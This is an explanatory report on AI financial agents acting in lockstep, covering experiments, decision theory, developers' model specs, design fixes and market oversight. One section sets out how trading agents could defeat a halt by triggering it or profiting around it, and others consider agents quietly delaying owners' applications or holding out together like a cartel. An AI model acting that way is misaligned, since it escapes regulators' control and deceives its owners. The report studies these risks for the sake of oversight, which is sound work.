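| Anand and colleagues | 30 copies of DeepSeek R1 | Redeem or stay | Unanimous when one choice was clearly best, otherwise split |
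| Fu and colleagues | 15 copies of one model, with seven models tested | Withdraw or stay, over 12 rounds | Bank failed in 27 of 35 runs |
| Lopez-Lira | Eight copies of GPT-4o with different roles | Trade one share | Behaviour differed by role |
| Ross and Lo | Four OpenAI models, each advising 1,000 invented clients | Choose a portfolio | Newer models gave clients more similar portfolios |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Seven models, each advising 800 real households | Choose a share of stocks | Same answer for the same household, different answers for different attitudes to risk |

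The task explains most of the disagreement. When Anand and colleagues changed only the fund's prospects in the prompt, their language models went from unanimous to split and back to unanimous. Models tend to find the best answer when it does not depend on other agents, but copies of the same model can answer differently when they have to guess about others.

Prompts matter too, as Lopez-Lira's traders show. Fewer of the fund's investors redeemed when Anand and colleagues described the same choice without mentioning a fund or investing. Describing the fund fully in ordinary language, without equations, made little difference.

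The studies also measure similarity in different ways, so their results can differ on how alike the agents are and still all be correct. Ross and colleagues measured whether models' trades rose and fell together. Fu and colleagues counted failed banks, and a bank can fail even if its depositors leave in different rounds.

The effect of a model's generation is less certain. In Ross and Lo's study, the GPT-5.4 models gave clients more similar portfolios than GPT-4o did, which fits the finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But the split among the fund's investors comes from a single model released in 2025. Newer models might be more likely to make the same guess about other investors, which would reduce the disagreement in the middle range. All of them might then stay, or all of them might redeem.

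### Whether owners' circumstances spread decisions out

Agents that reason identically can still act differently if their owners differ. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with data on American households that had answered the same question in both 2007 and 2009 about how willing they were to take financial risks. They changed only this answer in the prompt. Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model.

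AI agents may vary their financial advice between clients more than human advisers do, which counts against the premise that agents always respond more alike than people. Bakshi and colleagues cite research showing that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. Another study they cite found that a language model's advice responded about three times as strongly to clients' stated attitude to risk as human advice did.

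AI agents' decisions may vary with only one or two facts about the owner. For most of the models that Ross and Lo tested, stated attitude to risk accounted for 57 to 88 per cent of the weight in predicting the recommendation, far more than age or income. When Bakshi and colleagues described 100 households as completely unwilling to take risks, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of them, whatever their age, wealth or plans. Using more facts does not guarantee more varied decisions. GPT-5.4 relied less on a single fact than GPT-4o did, yet its clients' portfolios were more alike.

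Some of the differences between owners are also accidental. In the household survey, 41 per cent of people changed their answer about risk within two years, and much of this change was probably noise. Trying to correct for that noise can make advice more uniform. When Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that such answers were unreliable, the recommended share of stocks for the most cautious clients rose from 4 to 22 per cent, closer to the share recommended to everyone else.

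A good refinancing agent would have to consider the owner's loan, so decisions should differ between households. Suppose two households each pay 7.4 per cent interest and would pay $6,000 in fees to refinance. Under the threshold rule described earlier, the one that owes $800,000 should apply when the market rate falls by about 0.8 percentage points, to 6.6 per cent, while the one that owes $200,000 should wait for a fall of about 1.7 points, to 5.7 per cent. The threshold also depends on how likely the household is to move. For a $400,000 loan, it rises from 1.1 to about 1.4 points if the chance of moving in a given year is 25 per cent instead of 10.

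A cruder agent might ignore all this and advise everyone to refinance once rates fall by one point. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 often relied on simple rules like this for saving and investing, and that its recommendations bunched at round numbers. The results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.2 relied less on such rules when the researchers gave it a structured description of the person's finances, so an agent that can read its owner's loan documents might do better than one that has only what the owner types.

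Better agents could therefore make refinancing decisions less alike by replacing a common rule of thumb with thresholds that suit each household, but more alike by removing the mistakes and delays that now separate households with similar loans. Which effect is larger depends on how varied the loans are and how fast rates move. If the market rate fell from 7.4 to 6.4 per cent in a few days, every household in the example that owed more than about $490,000 would have reason to apply at once.

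### From advice to action

None of the experiments described here involved a mortgage or let an agent act on a consumer's real account. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, researchers have ways to measure herding in markets, but none of the studies it reviewed applied them to live trading by AI agents.

Bakshi and Choukhmane and their colleagues came closest to studying consumer use, because they used real households' details or requests that people had written themselves. About half of adults in the United States and Britain say they use AI for financial guidance. But both studies examined what models recommend, and people often ignore advice, which adds variety to their decisions. An agent with permission to act would remove that source of variety.

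Portfolio similarity is also a poor measure of lockstep, which depends on how decisions change. An owner with 80 per cent of her savings in stocks and another with 20 per cent have very different portfolios, but their agents could both sell a tenth of those stocks on the same morning. Two owners with identical portfolios cause no disturbance if their agents leave the money alone. In the study by Choukhmane and colleagues, GPT-5.2 tended to let portfolios drift as prices changed instead of trading to restore the original mix.

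Researchers could directly test how closely agents' refinancing decisions align by giving many agents a realistic range of loans, lowering the market rate over several simulated months and recording when each agent applies. Repeating the test with different models, data feeds and sets of loans would show how much each contributes to the bunching of applications.

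## Designing agents that take the crowd into account

The fifth premise of the lockstep argument is that making each agent serve its principal better does not remove the problem. If that is right, developers who want to remove it have to build something else into the agent. Engineers have faced similar problems on power grids and the internet, where millions of devices respond to the same signal.

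### Why a loyal agent does not hold back alone

If the agent in the opening example held back, its owner would lose about $270 a month and get almost nothing in return. Suppose every dollar of refinancing led investors to buy a dollar of ten-year bonds, and each $100 billion of buying lowered rates by a tenth of a percentage point. Refinancing one $400,000 loan would then lower rates by 0.0000004 percentage points, which is worth about a sixth of a cent a year on that loan. The owner wouldn't mind this effect anyway, since borrowers like lower rates.

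A capable agent that foresees a rush of applications might still wait out of self-interest. If the rush swamps lenders and they add a quarter of a point to their rates, an owner who borrows $400,000 at the peak pays about $1,000 a year more than one who borrows afterward. But if all the agents foresee the rush and wait until the same date, they only postpone it.

In the hedging loop, agents have a reason to hurry rather than wait. If hedging has pushed mortgage rates temporarily low, the best time to borrow is before they rise again, and past overshoots in long-term yields have mostly faded within months. The premise that acting in lockstep is individually rational therefore holds well for hedging, but less well for lenders' queues, where an agent can do better by waiting.

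### Choosing a policy for all the copies

This reasoning takes the other agents' decisions as given. But if the others run the same model and face similar loans, whatever leads one agent to apply will probably lead the rest to do the same. Some writers conclude that such an agent should choose as if it were deciding for all of them. Douglas Hofstadter, who made the case in *Scientific American* in 1983, called this superrationality. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a more formal version in 2017, called functional decision theory. On their view, an agent should choose the output that would have the best results if every copy of its decision procedure produced it. Under causal decision theory, the main rival, an agent should consider only what its own act causes. One agent's application doesn't cause the others, so under this theory it should apply at once.

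The two approaches can give very different answers. Suppose that lenders add a quarter of a point if all ten million households apply at once, and that this surcharge shrinks in proportion to the share of applicants who spread their applications over a month. Spreading out costs each owner about $167 in delayed savings. An agent that does it alone reduces the surcharge on its owner's loan by a hundredth of a cent a year. If copies of the agent serve a share q of the applicants and all of them spread out, each owner saves q × $1,000 a year. The first year's saving covers the $167 if q is above about one-sixth.

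The best common policy may have to include chance. In one of Hofstadter's puzzles, 20 people who cannot communicate each receive a letter. If exactly one of them replies, that person wins a billion dollars; otherwise nobody wins. Always replying and never replying both fail as common policies, because either all 20 people reply or none do. The best common policy is to roll a 20-sided die and reply only if it lands on one chosen number, which gives a 38 per cent chance that somebody wins. Refinancing agents face a similar problem, because there is a rush whether every copy applies today or every copy applies in two weeks.

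The reply depends on the copies deciding alike. Hofstadter invited 20 friends to play a game in which each could gain by defecting but all would do better if everyone cooperated, and 14 defected. Copies of a model should be more alike than friends, but Anand and colleagues' 30 copies of DeepSeek R1 split when the best choice depended on what the others would do. The reply works only if copies agree on exactly that kind of choice. An agent also has to estimate how many copies of itself are in the market. Its developer may know the number, but the agent normally does not.

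Even perfect agreement among the agents would protect only their owners. The owners share an interest in avoiding a surcharge or a run on their bank, but as borrowers they have no interest in preventing hedging from pushing mortgage rates too low. The costs of that fall on other people, such as investors and those who borrow after rates rebound. The best policy for the owners as a group might be to refinance together as fast as lenders allow. Agents that reason as a group might also hold out together for better terms, as a cartel would.

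### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks its model Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. It describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices". This is close to the argument about copies, but Anthropic's reason is more practical. The senders have different intentions, and Claude usually cannot tell which of them it is talking to. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

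The exercise would need to be adapted to cover lockstep. Anthropic's example concerns dangerous household chemicals, where each misuse does harm by itself. In a refinancing wave, every request is innocent and the harm depends on how many agents act at the same time. Anthropic comes closer to this problem when it warns that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, and it wants Claude to avoid making people's views more uniform. An agent could extend this concern from opinions to the timing of financial decisions, but it would have to make that connection itself.

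OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. One of the new version's five core values is harm minimization, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as including the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Whether that covers lockstep depends on whether the model's action is a single application, which has no foreseeable effect on interest rates, or all ten million applications by the same model, which together have one.

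OpenAI's updated Model Spec gives users more say over such effects by making the control of side effects a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own aim, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The company does not want to train models to decide which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. An agent that held back a loan application on its own initiative to protect the bond market would fit poorly with this approach.

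### Ways to break up the crowd

Developers can also design agents to spread out without having to reason about one another. The table shows the main options for refinancing and bank deposits.

| Design | What the agents do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random delay | Wait a random number of days before applying | Investors can anticipate the applications |
| Varied thresholds | Apply at slightly different mortgage rates | A large fall in rates passes all the thresholds at once |
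| Staged execution | Move a large sum in several parts | A household cannot easily refinance a tenth of its mortgage |
| Different models | Rely on models from several developers | Good models find the same right answer |
| A public aim | Weigh harm to the market against the owner's gain | The agent has to estimate that harm |

A random delay needs a source of randomness that differs between agents. In Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, a self-published experiment from November 2026, 40 copies of one Claude model each named a number from 1 to 100, and all of them chose 37. Another 40 were asked for a number that few of the others would give, and 18 chose 60. Most had tried to generate a random number from an identifier in their surroundings, but they all had the same identifier. A group whose copies each had a private token produced 32 different numbers, about as many as 40 rolls of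 a hundred-sided die would. Developers should therefore draw each delay with ordinary random-number software rather than ask the model to pick a day.

Splitting trades and mixing models can both fail to prevent a crash if there are enough agents. In simulations for *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), AI trading agents sold their entire holdings after a news headline. Splitting the sales raised the number of agents needed to crash the market, but the market still crashed in every run with 400 or more agents. When the agents were a mixture of three models, the market crashed in 92 per cent of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400.

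The most direct solution seems to be a public aim, where the developer instructs an agent to maximise its owner's saving minus some multiple of the damage to the market. But the agent would need to know how far hedging had pushed rates beyond what the news justified. Even with decades of data, economists' estimates of the loop gain range from 0.14 to about 0.8. Somebody, probably the developer, would also have to decide how much an owner should sacrifice for strangers.

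### Random delay in British car chargers

Rules meant to help the grid can make electric-car chargers start at the same time. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* define peak hours as 8am to 11am and 4pm to 10pm on weekdays. New British home and workplace chargers come with default charging hours that avoid these peaks, so large numbers of them could start at exactly 10pm. If a million 7-kilowatt chargers did so, demand would instantly jump by 7 gigawatts, roughly the output of several large power stations.

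The regulations therefore require each charger to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second. Spread over ten minutes, the million chargers would add about 12 megawatts a second. The delay applies whenever charging would start or its rate would rise or fall, since a sudden drop in demand can also disturb a grid. Chargers must support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. BSI's *Smart EV charging regulations requirements* explains that the delay is meant to keep the grid stable when many people charge at the same time.

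The owner can cancel the delay. It also does not apply if another system has already added an equivalent random delay, or if the charger is providing a service that requires a quick response to grid conditions. These exceptions probably do little damage, because a driver who plugs in overnight loses an average of five minutes and has almost no reason to cancel. The rule also requires no assessment of the state of the grid and no information about what other chargers are doing.

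### Congestion control on the internet

A computer sending data over the internet faces a harder problem, because the right speed depends on how much other computers are sending. In October 1986, data transfer between two sites in Berkeley, California, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Computers divide their data into packets, and an overloaded link drops some of them. Senders at the time responded by resending the missing packets, which kept the link overloaded.

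Van Jacobson and Michael Karels described a remedy in 1988 that became standard. Each sender treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and cuts its rate, then slowly speeds up again until it loses another. Suppose two computers share a link that can carry 40 packets per round trip, the time to send a packet and receive a reply. One computer sends 10 packets and the other 30. When the link overflows, they halve their rates to 5 and 15. Each then adds one packet per round trip, so they fill the link again at 15 and 25. After the next overflow, they reach 17.5 and 22.5. Each round halves the gap between them, although neither computer has any information about the other.

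This solution created its own lockstep problem. When a full link dropped packets from many senders at once, they all slowed down and later sped up together. In 1993, Sally Floyd and Jacobson proposed that routers, the machines that direct traffic, start dropping a few packets at random before the link was full, so that different senders would slow down at different times.

Refinancing agents could copy this approach by treating long processing times, or an unusually wide gap between mortgage rates and government bond yields, as a sign that lenders are overloaded. Each agent would then wait a random period before applying. Unlike a fixed delay, this would cost owners nothing in normal times.

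A computer that ignored the signal could take capacity from the others, and some programs get a larger share by opening several connections at once. The system has survived partly because operating systems include congestion control by default and few people have a reason to replace it. Mortgage borrowers have more at stake, and investors try to profit from predicting what they will do, a pressure that network congestion control doesn't face.

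### What delay costs and what it buys

Suppose that refinancing a $400,000 loan saves $4,000 a year in interest and the agent waits a random time of up to 30 days before applying. The average wait of 15 days costs the owner about $167, or 4 per cent of the first year's saving, and the longest wait costs about $333. The market rate may change during the wait, but if it is as likely to rise as to fall, the gains and losses should roughly cancel out across many households. If ten million households waited, they would lose a total of about $1.7 billion.

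A month's delay helps lenders handle medium-sized waves. American lenders now make about $5.5 billion of mortgages a day. If 400,000 households with such loans applied on one day, lenders would face a month's work at once. They could just keep up if those applications arrived over 30 days and they took no others. But even over 30 days, the ten million households in the opening example would submit $133 billion of applications a day, about 24 times what lenders normally handle. The agents would have to spread that wave over two years for lenders to keep up, which would cost each household $4,000 on average.

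Delay does much less to weaken the hedging loop, because investors hedge the refinancing they expect. Suppose a pool of mortgages has a duration of four years when investors expect little refinancing. Rates then fall, and investors become certain that every household's agent will apply within days. The pool's duration drops to nearly zero, and funds buy bonds to replace almost all of it. If the agents instead apply at random times over the next 30 days, the pool's average life is only about 15 days, or 0.04 years. The funds then have to replace a duration of about 3.96 years instead of nearly 4, so the delay cuts their buying by only about 1 per cent.

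Human borrowers slowed the loop more because they took more than three years, on average, to repay a loan worth refinancing. An agent could weaken hedging by about a quarter by waiting a year on average, but that would again cost the owner $4,000.

Varied thresholds instead change how many households respond to a given fall in rates. Suppose the loop gain is 0.1 when households' thresholds are spread over a percentage point. If agents squeeze the same thresholds into a quarter of a point, duration changes four times as fast in that range, and the loop gain there is about 0.4. A shock of 10 basis points then grows to about 17, compared with 11 when the thresholds are spread out. In reality the difference would be smaller, because investors start adjusting their estimates before rates reach the thresholds.

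Varying the threshold among agents also costs borrowers little. For a new $400,000 loan with $6,000 in refinancing fees, the right to refinance at Agarwal and colleagues' threshold of 1.12 points is worth about $18,500 in present value. Moving the threshold by 0.1 points in either direction reduces this by $60 to $70. If agents chose thresholds at random within 0.2 points on either side of the best one, the average loss would be about $90. The loss is small because, near the best threshold, waiting for a lower rate gains the borrower about as much as the delay costs.

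Agents would produce much of this variation just by giving each household the threshold that suits its loan. Adding random variation helps most where many households have similar loans, or where agents would otherwise all use a round number such as one point. Neither method would help much if rates fell suddenly and sharply.

### A simulated market of AI wealth managers

The most detailed test of these designs is Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), which simulates AI agents that manage clients' savings. In the main runs, the agents together hold 5 per cent of a stock market of 20 shares, with underlying returns drawn from 33 years of American data. Each agent forms a view of the shares from a signal common to all AI models, a signal specific to its own model, and its client's circumstances.

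An automatic risk check then runs every day. Half of the agents follow a volatility target, which reduces their holdings when prices swing more widely. Three in ten follow a loss limit, which halves their holdings after a loss of 15 per cent. The agents trade immediately, and their trades move prices, which affect the next day's risk checks. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves.

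Kohli calculates that the agents' views are as varied as those of about two independent decision-makers, however many clients the agents serve. The calculation assumes that 40 per cent of the variation in views is personal to the client. Of the rest, 48 per cent is common to all models. The remaining 52 per cent is shared only by agents on the same model, and the chance that two users have the same provider is 0.66, because one provider had 80.5 per cent of chatbot use in September 2026. The correlation between two agents' views is then

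0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

and the effective number of decision-makers is 1/0.49, or about 2.0. With countless equally popular providers, it would rise only to 3.5. The 48 per cent comes from Ross and colleagues' trading experiment, so this is not independent confirmation of their similar result.

Kohli measured the danger to the market as the five-day fall caused by the agents' own trading that is exceeded in only 1 per cent of five-day periods. This fall grew from 0.62 per cent when agents held 1 per cent of the market to 1.41 per cent when they held 5 per cent and 2.16 per cent when they held 15 per cent. But it did not grow when more agents shared a model. An agent that favours one share usually sells another to buy it, so similar views crowd agents into the same shares without making them sell the whole market. The risk checks do make them sell everything at once, because all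 the agents respond to the same volatility.

The next table shows how several changes affected tail liquidation when agents held 5 per cent of the market.

| Change | Effect on tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers | No measurable change (+0.2%) |
| Much more personal views | +6% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Varied settings for the risk checks | −52% |
| A breaker that caps agents' combined trading | −35% |
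| Spread trades, varied settings and the breaker together | −63% |

The breaker is milder than a market-wide halt because it limits only the agents. Once their combined trading passes 20 per cent of normal daily volume, it caps that trading at 10 per cent. It was active on 14.6 per cent of days when used alone, but on only 0.7 per cent when combined with the other two measures. The combination had no measurable cost for clients and reduced tail liquidation by 59 to 70 per cent under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

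The best measure depends on the rule that causes the selling. When every agent followed a volatility target, varied settings cut tail liquidation by 65 per cent, and slower trading cut it by 19 per cent. When every agent followed a loss limit, slower trading cut it by 34 per cent, while varied settings made no clear difference. According to Kohli, volatility targets respond mainly to a signal from outside the group, which slower trading cannot change. Loss limits cause large, sudden sales, and spreading these out reduces the further losses that would set off more selling. Clients with different holdings already reach their loss limits at different times, even with the same settings.

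A refinancing threshold resembles the volatility target because both respond to a market-wide signal. Kohli's result therefore supports varied thresholds over delay, as the hedging calculation does. However, the 63 per cent figure should not be applied to mortgages, because the simulation contains no bonds, loans or hedgers, and no traders who learn to anticipate the agents.

The finding about shared models also depends on how Kohli built the agents, which follow programmed rules and are not language models. Kohli set how many agents use each risk check, and with what settings, independently of which model they run on. In practice, sharing a model might cause agents to share a rule, for example if a popular model recommended the same volatility target to all its users. Using several models might help in that case, if they recommended different settings.

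### Faults in a shared model

Nagaraj and Lee appear to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that regulators should limit dependence on any single model before problems occur, because monitoring afterwards cannot remove the risk. In their mathematical account, separating agents into groups (segmentation) can limit the spread of trouble from one group to another, but it does not reduce the harm from a fault that every agent already has. Reducing that harm requires preventing the fault or ending the shared dependence.

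Nagaraj and Lee are mainly concerned with faults, while Kohli's main result concerns rules that work as intended, so they disagree less than they seem to. Kohli also tested a fault by making one provider's agents wrongly pessimistic for five days. Share prices fell by up to 1.05 per cent when the provider served about 80 per cent of agents, but by only 0.19 per cent when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider received the same false signal, prices fell by about 1.2 per cent whether or not one provider dominated.

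Using several models is a sensible precaution against a bad update or an attack on one provider. It offers little protection against false news that reaches every model, and none against a refinancing wave in which every model's decision is correct.

### Owners who want a faster agent

An agent that waits may lose customers to a rival that advertises that it never does. An owner who switched would save an average of $167 on the refinancing, a modest sum for something that happens every few years. But the advantage could grow in a rush, when the first applicants might also get the lowest rates. Chile's limits on pension switching similarly rewarded savers who acted first.

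Developers face the same temptation, because one with a small market share can remove the delay, attract customers and leave others to keep the market calm. Nagaraj and Lee describe a similar problem in cybersecurity, where firms underinvest because part of the benefit goes to others. They underinvest more when a failure at one firm would spread further.

A dominant developer has more reason than a small one to restrain its agents. In the earlier example of a lender surcharge, spreading out pays for itself within a year only if the cooperating agents serve more than about a sixth of applicants. A developer with half the market could meet that condition alone, but one with 2 per cent would need others to join. Concentration therefore makes coordination easier, although it also makes a single model's mistakes more dangerous. The incentive to restrain agents covers only harm to the developer's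 own customers, so it would not lead even a dominant developer to protect bondholders or later borrowers.

Varied thresholds are less vulnerable to defection than delays are. An owner can easily notice that an agent has waited three weeks, but has little reason to object to a threshold of 1.2 points instead of 1.1. Variation also costs less on average, and an owner who switched agents would find it hard to tell whether the new one was doing better.

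### Whether holding back is disloyal

Owners who asked an agent to save them money might reasonably feel cheated if they learned that it had been quietly delaying their applications for the good of the market. A developer that had agreed to such delays with a mortgage investor would be a shadow principal in Stocker and Lehr's sense, and an owner might not be able to tell whether the delays came from that agreement or from a sincere concern for stability.

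Anthropic allows for limits on loyalty, comparing Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not break safety codes that protect other people. The comparison works well where a code exists. A contractor who follows one is not being disloyal, and clients know that other contractors have to follow it too. No such code sets how long a refinancing agent should wait, so the agent or its developer would be writing the rule as well as following it.

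A developer could remove much of the objection by telling owners that the agent waits up to 30 days or slightly varies its threshold, stating the average cost and letting them turn the feature off. That would follow the example of the British chargers and suit OpenAI's emphasis on the user's choice. Disclosure matters even for varied thresholds, which few owners would notice. Anthropic does not want Claude to create false impressions through selective emphasis, and an agent would do so if it presented a randomly shifted threshold as the best one for the household.

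The right to cancel is safer for chargers than for mortgages. A driver gains five minutes by cancelling, whatever other drivers do. A homeowner gains most when rates have just fallen sharply and may soon rebound, which is also when many other owners are likely to cancel.

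## Market rules and oversight for populations of agents

Restraint built into an agent protects the market only while owners leave it on and rival developers copy it. Market rules don't depend on either condition, since an exchange can pause trading no matter who built the agents, and a new kind of mortgage contract would bind every borrower who signed it.

To weaken the mortgage loop, a rule has to lower one of the three quantities in its gain: how much mortgage duration changes when interest rates move, how much of that change investors hedge, or how far their hedging trades move rates. In a share market with automatic selling, the gain depends on how much selling a price fall triggers and how far that selling lowers prices.

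### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker pauses a market after a large price move, while a kill switch shuts off the programs that trade in it. In her 30 June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need similar guardrails to limit or stop all trading if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". She posed this as a question for research and left open who would use the switch and when. When agents act in lockstep, a trigger based on prices would work better than one based on finding a faulty model, because the agents may all be working as intended.

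Circuit breakers have a fairly good record in share markets. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) credits them with helping to contain flash crashes, in which prices collapse within minutes. A pause in trading gives people time to work out what is happening and gives slower traders time to come in and buy. If buyers held back in 1987 because they mistook mechanical sales for bad news, a pause might have helped them discover the mistake.

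But a circuit breaker does nothing until prices have fallen a long way. Kohli's simulated share market included the American rule that halts trading after a 7 per cent fall. When agents held 5 per cent of the market, their own trading lowered prices by less than 1.5 per cent in 99 out of 100 five-day periods. The halt took effect only in a deliberately harsh version of the simulation, on 0.32 per cent of days.

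Circuit breakers would work less well for mortgages. Households apply to many separate lenders, so there is no exchange to close. A regulator could order lenders to stop taking applications for a week, which would help them work through their backlog but do little to reduce hedging, because investors hedge the refinancing they expect. A random delay of up to 30 days would cut investors' hedge buying by only about 1 per cent. A pause in bond trading would leave hedgers with the same amount to buy when the market reopened, so it would help only if more sellers had arrived by then. The bond sell-offs of 1994 and 2013 took months, so a breaker designed for one-day crashes might never have triggered.

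### How agents could defeat a halt

Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, wrote his paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium in August 2026. He considers a scenario in which AI agents can predict how people will respond, but people cannot reliably predict the agents. He expects AI's advantages in finance to outweigh its risks, and presents the scenario as a bad case that authorities should prepare for.

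Trading agents could exploit a trading halt by deliberately triggering it to lock out rivals, or by taking positions that would profit when trading resumed. They could also strengthen the "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before an approaching halt and so bring it on. For example, if trading stops when an index has fallen 7 per cent and it has already fallen 6 per cent, anyone who needs to sell that day has to hurry.

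A household's refinancing agent is too small to trigger a halt on purpose, but it could easily contribute to a magnet effect. If lenders stopped taking applications each day once they had received $20 billion, every agent that knew the rule would apply just after midnight. Chile's limits on pension switching rewarded acting quickly in the same way.

Brunnermeier is more sceptical of kill switches. Trading programs supply most of the liquidity in modern markets, so they are usually the ones ready to buy when others sell. Shutting them off would remove those buyers and interrupt hedges. For example, an AI dealer might buy $100 million of mortgage bonds with a duration of four, planning to sell futures to offset the risk. If the switch cut it off before it sold them, the firm would lose about $4 million for each percentage point that rates rose. Once markets depend on such programs, he argues,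 the authorities may be unable to use the switch.

His objection is strongest if the switch turns off every agent. Turning off one faulty model would be less disruptive if it ran 10 per cent of the agents than if it ran 80 per cent, which is a reason to avoid depending on one provider. A kill switch for refinancing agents would do little harm, since households would keep their existing loans. But it would not help much, because borrowers could still apply on their own and investors would expect the rest of the refinancing to follow when the agents came back on.

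### Separate venues and human approval

Brunnermeier would instead divide markets in advance, with one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, people could still trade on the slow one, and the regulator could let essential business move there, which would make a kill switch more credible. The slow venue would also preserve people's trading skills. He compares the arrangement to watertight compartments in a ship and accepts that it would make markets less efficient in normal times.

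Shares pose a difficulty because the same company would trade on both venues. If its price fell by 10 per cent on the fast venue, buyers on the slow one would probably offer less too. Trading could continue on the slow venue, but it might be too small to absorb the sales that had overwhelmed the larger one.

Lenders could use a version of this idea by reserving staff for home buyers, so that a rush of refinancing did not delay them. That would protect some bystanders but would not weaken the hedging loop, because investors would have to respond to the expected refinancing regardless of which queue the applications were in.

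Another possible safeguard is to require a person to approve any action above a certain size. Brunnermeier notes that if the threshold is too high, agents act unchecked when it matters most, and if it is too low, people approve everything without looking. People also cannot judge a decision they do not understand. The approver would then be legally responsible without having real control. Breeden likewise doubts that a person could realistically check every action.

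Refinancing is easier to understand than an AI trading strategy because a homeowner can usually tell whether a new loan is cheaper. For the same reason, requiring homeowners' approval would not stop a wave of refinancing, since ten million owners could each examine a good offer carefully and accept it. Approval would still catch fraud and mistakes, and would add a few hours or days. That delay could be harmful in a fast market, as it was in 2022, when British pension funds had to sell gilts while their clients' trustees were deciding whether to provide cash.

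Financial firms still give most of their agents limited freedom. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes an October survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Among firms that answered the full survey, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 per cent let agents act within set restrictions, 22 per cent allowed conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent allowed broad autonomy.

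### What a supervisor would need to see

Halts and approvals take effect only once agents are acting. To intervene earlier, a supervisor would have to know how similar the agents are, and it cannot learn this by testing them individually.

Kohli's method needs only a total from each period. Each agent's trades are first put on a common scale, so that a typical trade counts as 1, with purchases positive and sales negative. Adding them up gives a total, S. If N agents trade, then

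effective number of decision-makers = N² / (average of S²)

If a million agents trade independently, most of their trades cancel out and S is typically about 1,000 in either direction. If the correlation between them is 0.01, S is typically about 100,000, and the effective number is 1,000,000² / 100,000², or 100. This matches the earlier formula without requiring the supervisor to see any individual agent's trades.

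Platforms can also keep their own totals secret. Two of them can agree on a random number, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts. Each reported figure is then meaningless by itself, but their sum is correct. Adding random noise to the sum gives individual clients further protection. When Kohli tested this with 2,000 simulated agents over 750 periods, noise about half as large as the typical total raised the measurement error only from 5 to 6.4 per cent.

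The method works best when agents trade often. Most households refinance only once in several years, so a supervisor would need a long record of applications, and quiet years would be a poor guide to busy ones. The supervisor could more usefully ask each developer to report the total value of the loans that its agents would refinance at each market rate. If the rate was 7.4 per cent and the reports showed $40 billion of applications at 6.8 per cent, $50 billion at 6.6 and $900 billion at 6.4, the supervisor could see the bunching well before rates fell to that level.

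Publishing those figures would help investors recognise a refinancing wave. It might also encourage traders to buy bonds in advance, pushing rates towards 6.4 per cent sooner. In 1987, some traders similarly sold shares ahead of the portfolio insurers. A supervisor could keep the figures confidential or publish them in broad bands, but either would make them less useful to the investors who might absorb the trades.

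### Which warning signs work

The number of firms that share a model, which regulators often worry about, may be a poor guide to the danger of a general sell-off. Kohli simulated 240 economies with different agents and markets, measured each for two and a half years, and tried to predict how severe the agents' worst selling would be over the next two and a half. The table shows how much of the variation in severity each measure predicted across the 80 economies Kohli set aside for testing.

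| Measure | Share of differences predicted |
|---|---|
| Index combining agents' total trading, market volatility and the price effect of trades | 56% |
| Variability of agents' total trading | 35% |
| Agents' share of the market | 23% |
| Similarity of agents' views | 12% |
| Concentration among model providers | None |

All 240 economies came from the same simulation, which had already shown that shared automatic rules caused most of the market-wide selling. The test therefore shows that the index can detect the causes Kohli built in, but not that it would work as well in real markets.

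A supervisor who watched only market volatility would have missed the danger. Volatility rose only from 19.5 to 19.7 per cent a year when agents held 15 per cent of the simulated market, because most of their effect came on a few bad days. Kohli also replayed past crises with agents added, and they were most dangerous in a fast fall. With 10 per cent of the market, they would have deepened the 2020 crash, when these shares fell 39.7 per cent, by 8.6 percentage points. In 2008, they would have made the lowest point 1.5 percentage points shallower, because they sold early and were already buying again.

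A register of shared models and data would still help show how far a single fault could spread, which in the simulation depended heavily on the provider's share of agents. The register would also need to include data feeds and default settings, because two apps that run on different models may both tell all their users to sell after a 15 per cent loss. The main difficulties would be keeping up with frequent updates and protecting information that rivals or attackers would want.

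### Simulations by central banks

Central banks have begun to study agents in groups. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a simulated market. Researchers will give portfolios to language-model agents and to simpler programs that follow fixed rules (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). They will compare how the two groups interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and look for conditions that make decisions more or less alike. They also plan to test how agents amplify stress and which interventions change their behaviour (BIS, *Project Logos* poster).

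The project was still under way in late November 2026, and no results have appeared. It is meant to produce a working prototype and a report. The project simulates professional portfolio managers, so its findings may not apply directly to household agents, which hold different loans and act less often.

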